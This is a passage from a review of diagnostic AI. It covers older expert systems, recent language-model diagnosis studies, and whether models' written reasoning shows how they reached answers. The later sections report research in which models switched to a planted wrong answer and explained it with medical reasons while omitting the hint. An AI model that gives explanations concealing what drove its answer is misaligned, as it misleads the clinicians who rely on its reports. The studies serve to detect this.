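The study was not randomized, so differences between the groups could have hidden a small benefit, although the women were similar in age, family history and breast density. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports that the first of two earlier studies by Fenton and colleagues found lower overall accuracy with the software, and the second found more recalls with no gain in sensitivity. However, *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning* cites a large British trial in which one reader with the software performed about as well as two readers.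 The software might therefore save labor where two people normally read each mammogram, even if it doesn't help an American radiologist reading alone.

Commenting on Lehman's results, Fenton (2015) called on Congress to end Medicare's payments for the software (*Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*). By 2016, more than 92% of American facilities offering digital mammography used the software (*How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*). These programs searched for hand-designed image features, so the findings do not apply to newer systems that learn from large collections of images.

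### Language models in practice

Doctors have adopted recent AI tools much faster than they did diagnostic programs, but mostly for tasks other than diagnosis. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* questioned 1,692 American physicians in January and February 2026. Of those who answered the question, 72% used AI for at least one purpose in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

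Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, compared with 12% in 2024. Over the same period, the share who used it to summarize research and standards of care rose from 13% to 39%. The survey covered all kinds of AI, so the 17% may include software that reads images. That figure may also miss some diagnostic use of language models, because a doctor who asks a chatbot about a puzzling patient might count that as looking up research.

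Language models can read a case as a doctor wrote it, so doctors no longer have to enter findings one by one in a special vocabulary, and nobody has to keep disease profiles up to date. But a doctor who uses a separate chatbot still has to copy information from the record, which raises privacy questions. In the survey, 71% of physicians were concerned about patient privacy with AI tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for tools their institution provided. Integration with electronic records was among their top requirements for adopting AI.

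Liability appears to worry doctors more than it did in 1981. Clear rules on who is responsible for errors ranked first among seven regulatory measures that might increase physicians' trust in AI, and 31% of physicians made them their top choice. Coverage by standard malpractice insurance was another main requirement. Physicians also want better evidence, and 88% consider it important that a trusted organization validate a tool's safety and effectiveness and continue to monitor it.

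Doctors still have to decide to consult an AI model unless someone builds it into their routine. In the trial in Pakistan that planted errors in ChatGPT's advice, some doctors never consulted ChatGPT. The AMIE study in Boston avoided this problem because the system interviewed patients before their appointments.

Patients can now also ask a language model themselves, but the American Medical Association survey provides only doctors' impressions of how many do. Thirty percent of physicians thought most of their patients probably used AI, while only 8% said most of their patients told them so. Forty percent wanted patients to use AI at least sometimes to interpret new symptoms before a visit, and 35% wanted them to do so rarely or never.

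## How do language models do, and what do their tests leave out?

In three large evaluations from 2025 and 2026, language models diagnosed about as well as doctors, or better. A fourth reported that 21 models failed on more than 80% of their initial differential diagnoses. Much of this disagreement comes from how the researchers marked the answers. The newer tests share some faults with the trials of older programs, and they have a new one, because a model's training data may have included the test cases and their answers.

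### Published puzzle cases

Researchers still test diagnostic systems on clinicopathological conferences (CPCs), the published cases that Miller's team used to test INTERNIST-I in 1982. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave 143 of these cases to o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024 that reasons step by step before answering. The right diagnosis was on the model's list in 78% of cases and in first place in 52%. The model also proposed the next test to order, which two doctors judged correct in 87.5% of the cases they could score and unhelpful in 1.5%.

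*Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) turned the conferences into CPC-Bench, a standard set of ten tasks. On 377 cases published between 2015 and early 2025, OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% and among its top ten in 84%. Another language model, GPT-4.1, marked the answers. It agreed with doctors' marks about 86% of the time on a sample of earlier lists of diagnoses, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

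For comparison, Buckley and colleagues used an earlier study in which 20 specialists in internal medicine worked on 302 conference cases and could search for anything online. They ranked the right diagnosis first in 24% of cases and among their top ten in 45%. The experts who discussed the cases at the conferences did far better, scoring 86% on cases from the 2000s and 2010s, while o3 scored 87%. Even this comparison may favor o3. Its 87% is much closer to its top-ten score than to the 60% of cases in which it ranked the right diagnosis first, so it may have had several guesses where the expert committed to one. Whether a model beats doctors on these cases therefore depends on which doctors it is compared with. The 1982 trial had a similar gap between the discussants and the hospital's clinicians.

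Buckley and colleagues also built Dr. CaBot, which uses o3 to write a full discussion of a case in the style of a conference expert. It can search a large index of medical abstracts, and it receives two earlier discussions to imitate. Five doctors compared CaBot's text with the expert's for 27 cases, without knowing which was which. They identified the source correctly in only 16 of 62 comparisons, fewer than expected from guessing. They also rated CaBot's text higher for overall quality, justification of the diagnosis and citations. These ratings show that doctors found the discussions convincing, but they don't measure how often the diagnosis was right.

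In the *Science* study by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, doctors graded how well write-ups of 20 teaching cases, each in four stages, documented clinical reasoning. The model o1-preview got a perfect score on 78 of 80 write-ups, compared with 28 of 80 for experienced doctors and 16 of 72 for residents. But o1-preview was not significantly better than the doctors or GPT-4 at including the dangerous diseases that a doctor must not miss in its first list of possible diagnoses for each case. Only 18 cases had such diseases, so the test could have missed a modest advantage, but not one as large as the gap in the write-ups.

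The model also did much better than doctors at deciding what to do next for a patient. On five written cases, o1-preview scored 89%, while doctors scored 34% with their usual references and 41% with GPT-4.

Researchers tested base rates directly by asking o1-preview to estimate the probability of a disease before and after a test result in five primary care cases. They compared its answers with those of 553 doctors and other practitioners. o1-preview did slightly better than GPT-4 overall, and much better than both GPT-4 and the practitioners at estimating the probability of heart disease after a test. The practitioners' estimates varied far more than the model's, but some of that is to be expected when comparing hundreds of people with 100 answers from a single model.

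### Memorized test cases

The conferences appear in a famous journal with their answers, so a model could name the disease by recalling the article rather than by working from the findings. Miller's team could guard against a related problem by testing INTERNIST-I on a year of previously unused cases. Finding such cases is harder with a language model, because companies do not disclose exactly what text they trained their models on.

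One way to check whether the model relied on memory is to compare cases published before and after its training data ends. The list from o1-preview included the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier conference cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that could easily be chance. These percentages imply that only 34 of the 143 cases were new to the model, so the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 10 points in favor of the new cases to 23 points in favor of the old ones. The check makes it unlikely that the model relied mainly on memory, but it does not rule out that memory helped substantially. Buckley and colleagues also found similar results on newer cases.

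Another part of CPC-Bench provides indirect evidence that o3 was not recognizing articles from their opening lines. When o3 received only the first event in a patient's history, it listed the right disease in 27% of cases, and its accuracy rose by 29 percentage points by the fifth event. If it had recognized the articles, it should have done better at the start.

Researchers can also test models on unpublished cases. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave o1-preview six of the cases that Berner's team had collected for its 1994 comparison of four programs. Researchers had kept these cases private to prevent memorization. The model's median score was 97%. In Goh's trial, GPT-4 had scored 92% on the same cases, and doctors with their usual references had scored 74%. Memorization cannot explain o1-preview's high score, but six cases are very few, and its lead over the doctors fell just short of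 statistical significance. The 2025 comparison with DXplain also used unpublished cases to prevent memorization.

A system that can search the web or a library may also find the answer by looking up the article about the case. Buckley and colleagues therefore removed each case's own abstract from CaBot's search results. The surest protection is to test a model on new patients who had not yet been diagnosed when its training ended.

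### Emergency records from Boston

The final experiment in the *Science* study used such patients. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), the researchers randomly selected 80 people who came to the emergency room of a Boston hospital during two weeks and were then admitted to a general ward or intensive care. The published results cover 76.

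The researchers took each patient's record at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient, when an emergency doctor had finished, and when the patient reached the ward. They gave it to o1, the older GPT-4o and two experienced specialists in internal medicine, and each listed up to five diagnoses. Two other doctors read the whole chart, including follow-up visits, to settle the final diagnosis, and then graded the lists. Software had put all the lists into the same format, and the graders usually could not tell whether a person or a model had written a list.

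| Exact or very close diagnosis on the list | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's first assessment | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| After the emergency doctor | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| On admission | 82% | 79% | 70% |

At the first assessment, o1 diagnosed 51 patients correctly, and the better of the two doctors diagnosed 42. By admission, o1's lead had shrunk to two patients. Two doctors are a small sample, and the graders gave the same score only 54% of the time before they discussed their differences. Still, this is much better evidence than another set of puzzle cases, because nobody had tidied the patients' notes for a test and the people who wrote them did not know how the case would end.

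The notes contained other people's diagnostic work, including a presumptive diagnosis in the nurse's record and the treating doctors' assessments and plans in the later notes. Both o1 and the two comparison doctors could build on these. The study did not score the treating doctors, so it does not show how often o1 would have corrected them. Everyone in the sample was also ill enough to need a hospital bed. Serious diseases are rarer among the many emergency patients who go home, so the results could be different for them.

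Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, told the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that the study shows the models' diagnostic performance is not just a product of artificial cases. He added that this does not mean deploying a model would improve patients' care (Narang, *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, 2026).

### The 80% failure rate

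Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) published *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* seventeen days before the *Science* study appeared, and their results seemed to conflict with it. They tested 21 models, from Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages. They first gave a differential diagnosis based on the patient's history and examination, then answered questions about which tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment.

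*AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, an announcement from the researchers' hospital group, Mass General Brigham, reported that every model failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time, but reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the information.

To answer the manual's questions, a reader selects all the correct options from a list. The models answered in free text, and medical students matched each answer to the options. An answer counted as a "failure" unless it named every correct option and no incorrect one. For example, if five of eight listed diseases belong in the differential, a model that names those five and one of the other three gets seven of the eight right, but its answer counts as a failure.

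This rule produces high failure rates even when most of the individual judgements are right. If a model judges each of eight options correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all eight right is

0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

and its failure rate is 83%. A final-diagnosis question probably has only one correct option, so there are fewer ways to fail it.

With partial credit, the gap between the two stages is much smaller. In a commentary, the physician Peter Attia puts accuracy on the differential at about 75%. This fits what Rao and colleagues calculated, that accuracy was 21 points lower for differential diagnoses than for final ones. The models were still weakest at the early stage, but "wrong about a quarter of the time" describes their performance there better than "failed more than 80% of the time".

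The study's summary score, PrIME-LLM, also makes the models look worse than their accuracy does. Rao and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on the five kinds of question as the corners of a pentagon and measured its area. If the accuracies are *a* to *e*, the score is

(ab + bc + cd + de + ea) ÷ 5

This score is meant to penalize uneven performance, but a model that is equally accurate on every kind of question scores the square of its accuracy, so 90% becomes 0.81. Overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%, which squares to between 0.66 and 0.81. The actual scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78, so squaring accounts for most of the drop from accuracy to score.

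The *Science* study marked its emergency cases much more leniently. A list of five diagnoses passed if one was the final diagnosis or very close to it, whatever the other four were. The same list can therefore pass under this rule and fail under the other study's. Both studies tested o1, which failed on more than 80% of the differentials under the stricter rule and succeeded for 67% of patients at the nurse's first assessment under the lenient one.

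The lenient rule does not penalize wrong suggestions, while the strict one penalizes a harmless extra disease as much as a fatal omission. Results under the strict rule are also harder to interpret because Rao and colleagues did not test doctors on the same questions, and doctors might have failed most of the differentials too.

Rao and colleagues conclude that language models settle on a single answer too early, while doctors keep their uncertainty and refine it. The failure rate cannot establish this, because a model that listed too many diseases would also fail. In the Boston records, doctors depended more on later information than o1 did. Their accuracy rose by 24 and 20 points between the first assessment and admission, while o1's rose by about 15. Both did worse with less information, so a low score early in a case doesn't by itself show a fault specific to language models.

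The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, and the models had no access to search. These choices make the models easier to compare, but users of the best systems in 2026 would often have both reasoning and search. The models may have seen the cases, which are free online, but that should have raised their scores, so memorization is less of a concern for the main finding.

### Models that ask the questions

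Giving a model a case in stages is more realistic than giving it the whole case at once, but someone else has still decided what to ask and which tests to order. The AMIE study tested a system that had to take the patient's history itself.

Between April and November 2025, 100 patients at the Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment, while a doctor watched by video link. The doctor never had to stop a conversation for safety. Brodeur and colleagues analysed 98 of the cases. AMIE's list of up to seven diseases included the final diagnosis, or something very close, in 90% of them. That diagnosis was in the top three in 75% and first in 56%. Doctors who did not know the source of each list found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's diagnoses and those of the patients' own clinicians, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and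 better value for money.

The comparison with the clinicians is hard to interpret. Unlike AMIE, they could examine the patient. But they had also received AMIE's transcript, and they reported missing the chance to read it in only 16 of the 60 surveys they returned. Their diagnoses were therefore not independent of AMIE's.

The reference standard had the same problem and was weakest for the 52 patients whose diagnosis no test had confirmed. AMIE tended to be more accurate for these patients than for the 46 with a confirming test. The 52 may have had simpler illnesses, or the clinicians may have adopted some of AMIE's suggestions.

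The patients were a selected group too. The clinic had 1,452 urgent visits during the study, but the researchers excluded emergencies, pregnancy, mental health problems and people who had only a phone to chat on. Participants were younger than the clinic's usual patients. After 50 conversations, the team switched AMIE to a smaller, faster model, so the results combine two versions.

AMIE's confidence was a poor indicator of whether it was right. Its uncertainty fell by a similar amount over the conversation whether or not its final list contained the correct diagnosis.

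Newer systems have done well in simulations where they must also request information. In October 2026, *Science* published a study of Microsoft's MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays five doctors with different jobs. One proposes diagnoses, another chooses tests, and a third looks for evidence against the leading idea. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that it correctly diagnosed about 83% of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with about 36% for doctors who could look things up. The tests MAI-DxO chose also had a lower estimated cost, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026).

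In one case, a patient had been falling for months, with weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve problems, ordered several tests and ended with a vague explanation with many factors. MAI-DxO connected the gum and tooth problems with the patient's earlier stomach surgery and low-fruit diet, and ordered a vitamin C test that confirmed scurvy. The researchers found that GPT-5 and o3 sometimes stuck to their first idea in this way. So Rao and colleagues' explanation may be right for some cases, though their failure rate does not prove it.

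The doctors' 36% should be read with the same caution as the CPC-Bench comparison, because these doctors were generalists working on cases that a journal had published for their difficulty. The gap is smaller but still large in simulations of everyday practice. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Satalkin, 2026) compared eight physicians with a medical system called Doctorina and four general models in 150 invented primary care consultations in Polish. Doctorina's first diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis in 82% of consultations, compared with 57% for the physicians. Among the general models, Kimi K3 came closest to Doctorina on diagnosis, and Claude Opus 5 had the highest scores for managing the patient, by a small margin.

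These results strongly suggest that language models can handle the open-ended start of a case. They do not show how well the newest models do with real patients, who forget things, contradict themselves and mention symptoms unrelated to their illness. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at an American medical center.

### Old and new test designs

Some recent tests repeat weaknesses of the 1982 trial that the Leeds team had avoided a decade earlier:

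| Test | Source of the findings | Cases | What counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds program, 1971 | Doctors' first examination, before the diagnosis | 304 emergency patients, nearly all who came | Final diagnosis in first place |
| INTERNIST-I, 1982 | Article written after the diagnosis | 19 puzzle cases | Each of 43 diagnoses, definite or in first place |
| CPC-Bench, 2025 | Articles written after the diagnosis | 377 puzzle cases | Final diagnosis in first place or top ten |
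| Boston emergency records, 2026 | Hospital notes written during care | 76 random patients who were admitted | Exact or very close diagnosis among five |
| Staged cases, 2026 | Teaching text written around a known answer | 29 teaching cases | Every correct option and no incorrect one |
| AMIE, 2026 | AMIE's own conversation, before the visit | 98 volunteers at one clinic | Exact or very close diagnosis among up to seven |

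A person who writes up a case after learning the answer tends to keep the details that turned out to matter. CPC-Bench tested one part of this effect by removing normal findings, such as a scan that showed no enlarged lymph nodes. Such findings often hint at what a doctor suspected, because someone had to decide to look. Without them, the models' share of correct first choices fell by only 4 to 5 points. But the cases still included the abnormal findings, which were also there because a doctor had chosen the right examination or test.

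The emergency records avoid hindsight, but past records have other limits. If the doctor didn't ask about recent travel, the answer isn't in the notes, even if o1 would have asked. Nobody acts on the model's list, so the test can't show whether a good suggestion would have led to earlier treatment or a bad one to an unnecessary biopsy.

Most of the new tests also give credit for a single right label. The 1982 trial was stricter, counting every major diagnosis a patient had as well as the diseases the program named wrongly. If a patient has pneumonia, a failing heart and a drug reaction, a list that contains only the pneumonia could count as a complete success in a test with one final diagnosis per patient. Lists of five, seven or ten diagnoses also make success easier than the Leeds rule did. AMIE would score about 56% under that rule, not 90%, though its cases covered far more than seven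 conditions.

Defenders of language models can reply that the old programs could not have taken most of these tests. INTERNIST-I lacked many diagnoses and accepted findings only in its own vocabulary. Buckley and colleagues counted 4,009 different diagnoses in a century of conferences, about eight times as many as INTERNIST-I covered, and did not have to remove cases to suit the models. In Boston, o1 read the notes as nurses and doctors had written them. Because of this advance, gaps in a list of diseases or mistakes in data entry no longer explain most errors.

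A language model can read any note, but it still depends on what the note contains. When o3 received only the images and tables from conference cases, it ranked the right diagnosis first in 19%, compared with 60% when it read the text. The text includes the patient's history as well as doctors' descriptions of the scans, so the gap does not measure skill with images alone. On multiple-choice questions that showed an image with no description, o3 was right 67% of the time overall and 55% of the time for X-rays and other scans. Newer models may do better. In June 2026, Rodman thought models were very good at combining information that a doctor has gathered, or at collecting it from a patient in conversation, but poor at the rest of the work, such as examining the patient, noticing hesitation in a voice, or phoning someone who knows what happened.

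## Do explanations show how an answer was reached?

Doctors gave o1-preview's written reasoning almost perfect marks, and they usually couldn't tell CaBot's case discussions from an expert's. An explanation can be rated highly without showing how the answer was reached. MYCIN's explanations did show this, because the program took them from a record of the rules it had used. A language model keeps no such record in words, and in tests, language models' explanations have often left out something that changed the answer.

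### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN's explanations began as a tool for programmers. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the code for the rule the program was working on, so that the team could find faults. The team agreed that showing the same rules in English would partly explain to a doctor why the program was asking a question, so they wrote software to translate them.

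*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives an example from MYCIN. The program displayed a question about whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. MYCIN printed its current goal, which was to identify the group of bacteria the organism belonged to, and listed what it had already established about the organism's staining, shape and need for oxygen. It also printed the rule that would use the doctor's answer. Under that rule, if the infection began outside hospital, there was strong evidence (a certainty factor of 0.8) for a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. Typing WHY again moved up a level, to the goal of naming the organism, and typing HOW moved down. When the doctor asked how the stain result had been obtained, MYCIN showed that the doctor had supplied it in answer to question 11.

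MYCIN could explain its answers because it kept a history of each consultation. For every goal, the history recorded the questions asked, the rules tried, whether each rule succeeded and, if not, why. The explanations were faithful because MYCIN displayed the same rules it had run.

A faithful explanation can expose a doubtful step. In another consultation, a doctor asked how MYCIN had concluded that a patient had not received steroids, which weaken the immune system. The doctor had said only that the patient did not have weakened defenses against infection. From this, MYCIN used one rule to conclude that the patient's immune system was not suppressed, and another to conclude with complete certainty that the patient had taken no steroids. A doctor who read this explanation could object that some patients on steroids have no obvious weakness, and could check the drug chart.

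### Tracing a step and justifying it

In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey describes the team's attempt to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolors the teeth, but MYCIN did not contain this explanation, so a student could display the rule but couldn't find the reason for it by typing WHY again. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls knowing what every word of the rule meant and still not understanding why it was correct.

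MYCIN could trace a step by showing which rule led from the child's age to the decision against tetracycline, but it could not justify the step by giving the medical reason for the rule. The difference matters most when a case is unusual. A doctor who knows that tetracycline can stain children's teeth can decide to accept the staining if no other drug will treat a deadly infection, while someone who knows only the rule has no basis for making an exception.

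Some of MYCIN's behavior had no medical basis. A question about alcoholism might come before one about steroids only because the program tried rules in the order the team had entered them. A student trying to learn how an expert investigates a case could easily have mistaken this order for a strategy.

A justification can also be satisfying but false. Clancey gives the example of low glucose in the spinal fluid, a sign of bacterial meningitis. Medical students had long remembered this sign by picturing the bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited that explanation, but the sign is still useful, and the picture is still a useful way to remember it.

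Clancey wrote a program to supply some of the missing reasons. It restated the evidence in 40 of MYCIN's meningitis rules as steps in the course of an infection. For the rule linking alcoholism to one kind of bacterium, the program's explanation was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and also weakens the patient's defenses. A student could learn much more from this explanation than from the rule, but it was a less literal account of how MYCIN reached its answer, because MYCIN's rule went straight from alcoholism to the bacterium without those steps.

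### The right finding with the wrong cause

INTERNIST-I could give an explanation that looked medically sound but reversed cause and effect. For example, it attributed a patient's low potassium to hepatic encephalopathy, a condition that low potassium can help cause. Miller and colleagues call the program's six wrong attributions its greatest failing in the trial.

The error came from the form of the disease profiles. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, chronic alcoholism and bilirubin in the urine both have an evoking strength of 2 and a frequency of 4. Alcoholism causes the disease, and the disease causes the bilirubin, but the entries don't show this difference. Links between diseases had labels such as "causes" and "predisposes to", but findings had only numbers.

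Better numbers would not have separated cause from effect. Suppose that, of 100 patients with liver disease, 20 have both low potassium and encephalopathy, 10 have only low potassium, 10 have only encephalopathy, and 60 have neither. Two thirds of the patients with low potassium have encephalopathy, and two thirds of those with encephalopathy have low potassium. The counts could be the same whether low potassium caused the encephalopathy, encephalopathy caused the low potassium, or a drug caused both. To tell these apart, a program needs other information, such as which problem appeared first, how one could produce the other, or what happens when a doctor corrects the potassium.

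INTERNIST-I set aside any finding it had attributed to a disease, so it never looked for the cause of the low potassium. Its explanation was faithful to the attribution it had made, but that attribution was wrong. Miller and colleagues wanted to list predisposing factors separately from a disease's effects. They also wanted the program to attribute a finding to a disease only after confirming the bodily process that connected the two.

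### How researchers test a language model's explanation

A language model's reasoning trace is text that the model generates, like the answer itself. The trace may help produce the answer, because each word becomes part of the input for the next. But the model's internal calculations may also favor an answer before the trace begins, and the model may then write steps that lead to that answer and could look the same as a trace that helped produce it.

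Asking the model which it was does not settle the matter. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, cite work by Zeng and colleagues in which models often wrongly predicted how changing a prompt would change their own answers. Researchers therefore have to intervene and see what happens. They mainly do this in three ways:

- *Plant a hint.* Researchers ask a question with and without a suggested answer. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a complete explanation should mention it.
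- *Alter the trace.* They cut the trace short, insert a mistake or reword it, then have the model answer from the new version. If a mistake in a crucial step makes no difference, the answer probably did not depend on that step.
- *Remove what the explanation cites.* They delete a cited finding from the question and ask again. If the answer stays the same, the finding was not necessary for it.

Few researchers have applied such tests to medicine. In *Critique of impure reason*, Sim and Chen (2025) distinguish a medical model's conclusion from the process that produced it, and find that nearly all studies evaluate only the conclusion.

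### Hints in medical questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested three widely used models from 2025 on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. They first asked the questions without a hint, then again with an added line naming a wrong option as correct.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
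| Right without a hint | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Right with a wrong hint | 27% | 17% | 15% |
| Chose the wrong option in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Mentioned the wrong hint | almost never | 51% | almost never |

Without a hint, the models would rarely have chosen these wrong options, so the hint was the main reason for most of the wrong answers. ChatGPT and Gemini almost always gave medical reasons without mentioning the hint. Even Claude followed the hint without mentioning it in at least 29% of cases (80 − 51). Software searched the explanations for references to the hint. It could have missed subtle ones, but it agreed with people's judgements in the sample the researchers checked.

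The size of the drop in accuracy is less surprising than the omission of its cause from the explanations. The hint stated the answer as a fact, and developers train these models to cooperate with their users, so a model might reasonably have assumed the hint was correct. Afolabi and colleagues make a similar point but argue that a safe medical model should examine such a claim critically. In a real consultation, the equivalent might be a referral letter with the wrong diagnosis. A doctor reading the model's explanation would want to know that the diagnosis came from the letter.

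A subtler cue had almost no effect. The researchers showed the models three example questions whose correct answer was always B, then asked a question whose correct answer was not B. The models wrongly chose B only 1% to 2% of the time, so there was hardly any influence for their explanations to leave out.

The researchers judged only the explanations that the models returned. A model may also write a longer trace that the user does not see, and that trace could have mentioned the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this kind of gap between the trace and the final answer in openly available reasoning models. Doctors normally read the answer, so an omission there matters even if the trace was complete.

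### Removing the cited evidence

In the same study, each model gave up to five reasons for its answer and copied the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers blacked out one set of quoted words at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time.

Afolabi and colleagues take this as likely evidence that many of the reasons had not produced the answers. They add that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right ones wrong. But the models had few wrong answers to correct (ChatGPT had eight), so even a high rate meant very few corrections. Overall accuracy fell by one to five percentage points, so the deletions made more answers wrong than they corrected.

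The 10% figure is also weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems, because a good diagnosis often has more support than it needs. Suppose a disease has a base rate of 10% and a patient has three independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 10. Together they raise the probability of the disease to about 99%. Removing any one finding still leaves it at about 92%, so the diagnosis would stay the same even though all three contributed. This kind of test would also have counted the purple rash in one of MYCIN's meningitis cases as unnecessary, although the program had used it.

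*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) describes a similar test with 150 questions and six models, most of them small or older. Each model named the concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one at a time. Removing a concept changed the answer 23% of the time.

One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini answered that tests would show low parathyroid hormone because the baby had DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. Removing the small jaw and cleft palate from the question did not change this answer, but removing the heart defect did. The model had also cited the mother's substance use, and removing that made no difference. Bolla and colleagues counted the other two concepts it cited, DiGeorge syndrome and a lack of parathyroid hormone, as genuine causes of the answer.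 But these were the model's own conclusions rather than findings in the baby, so it is unclear what removing them from the question meant.

Removing a cited concept changed 40% of wrong answers but only 21% of right ones. Bolla and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that models often reach right answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A simpler explanation is that a model that is unsure will often change its answer after any edit and is also more likely to be wrong. Consistent with this, on questions where MedGemma, Google's medical model, gave its usual answer in fewer than 70% of repeated runs, removing a cited concept changed the answer 90% of the time. If these changes were a sign of faithful explanations, MedGemma's explanations would have been most faithful when its answers were least stable, which is hard to believe.

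The study also found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 9% of the concepts they cited. The 9% figure may exaggerate how much their reasons differed. When a single model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers shared only 3% to 14% of their cited concepts, perhaps partly because the method counted different wordings as different concepts.

### Results outside medicine

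Researchers have done more of this work with general questions and puzzles. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%. A test that used only harmful hints would have made its explanations look almost completely open.

Explanations that leave out help the model used could be a particular problem in medicine, because patients' notes often contain other people's diagnoses, as the Boston emergency records did. If a model takes its diagnosis from such a note but explains it entirely from the symptoms, the reader will think the model reached the same diagnosis independently.

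*Lie to Me* also cites a study in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though that study tested only one kind of hint. Other researchers had altered the traces of Claude models by cutting them short, adding mistakes and rewording them. Together, these studies suggest that a model's faithfulness varies with the task and with how the trace is built.

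Some researchers object to the hint test. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a reply whose central claim is that a trace can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to look for evidence for option B, and the trace might accurately report the evidence it then used, so the explanation would be incomplete but not invented. The paper also cites work on how much measured faithfulness depends on the method used to classify traces. These objections make it hard to give a single percentage for how faithful a model is, but a reader who needed to know about the hint still would not learn of it from a trace that omits it.

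### What rubrics for written reasoning measure

Many medical studies evaluate reasoning with a rubric, a list of qualities or points that a grader looks for in the text. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) traces several of these rubrics to tools for assessing trainee doctors. Graders using one of these tools, IDEA, check whether a note summarizes and interprets the case, gives a differential diagnosis, explains the reasoning and considers alternatives. Graders using the original version agreed only moderately, scoring 0.53 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. With a revised version, agreement was 0.84.

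Newer rubrics were made for language models. MedR-Bench compares a model's reasoning with reasoning taken from published reports of 1,453 cases. The steps that models gave were mostly accurate, but the models left out critical ones. Jiang and colleagues also describe a study by Ismail's team, who wrote five difficult scenarios and weighted each criterion by its importance to safety. The models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of the most critical ones, a gap that an unweighted score would have hidden.

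Reviewers can therefore use rubrics to find missing steps, false statements and contradictions. *Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors* gives an example of a contradictory explanation, according to which a patient had received only invasive mechanical ventilation because nobody had intubated the patient. That treatment requires intubation, so a reader can reject the argument without knowing how the model works.

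Researchers increasingly use language models as graders too, and high agreement between graders can be misleading. Jiang and colleagues cite an audit of 21 such models in which simple agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than agreement corrected for chance. Agreement between MYCIN's evaluators also looked much weaker when it was compared with chance in a similar way.

Even a perfectly reliable rubric cannot show whether an explanation describes how a model reached its answer. Suppose one model takes a diagnosis from a referral letter, then writes a complete, accurate argument for it from the patient's symptoms. Another model reaches the same diagnosis from the symptoms and writes the same argument. Both arguments must get the same score. Jiang and colleagues therefore limit their proposed rubric to "expressed clinical reasoning" and warn that a score is not direct evidence of the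 model's internal process. They have not yet tested whether graders using the rubric agree.

Readers without a rubric face the same limit. Afolabi and colleagues asked five doctors and ten laypeople to rate the three models' answers to 30 questions from patients. The doctors saw differences in accuracy and completeness, but the laypeople rated all three models similarly well. The doctors reported invented facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings. Models with a serious problem in one test can therefore give answers that read well in another. The ratings don't show that the doctors overlooked anything, because these questions were different from those with the hints.

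### Reading a model's internal activity

As a model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers, called activations, which researchers can record. If researchers could translate these reliably, they could compare what the model wrote with what it was calculating.

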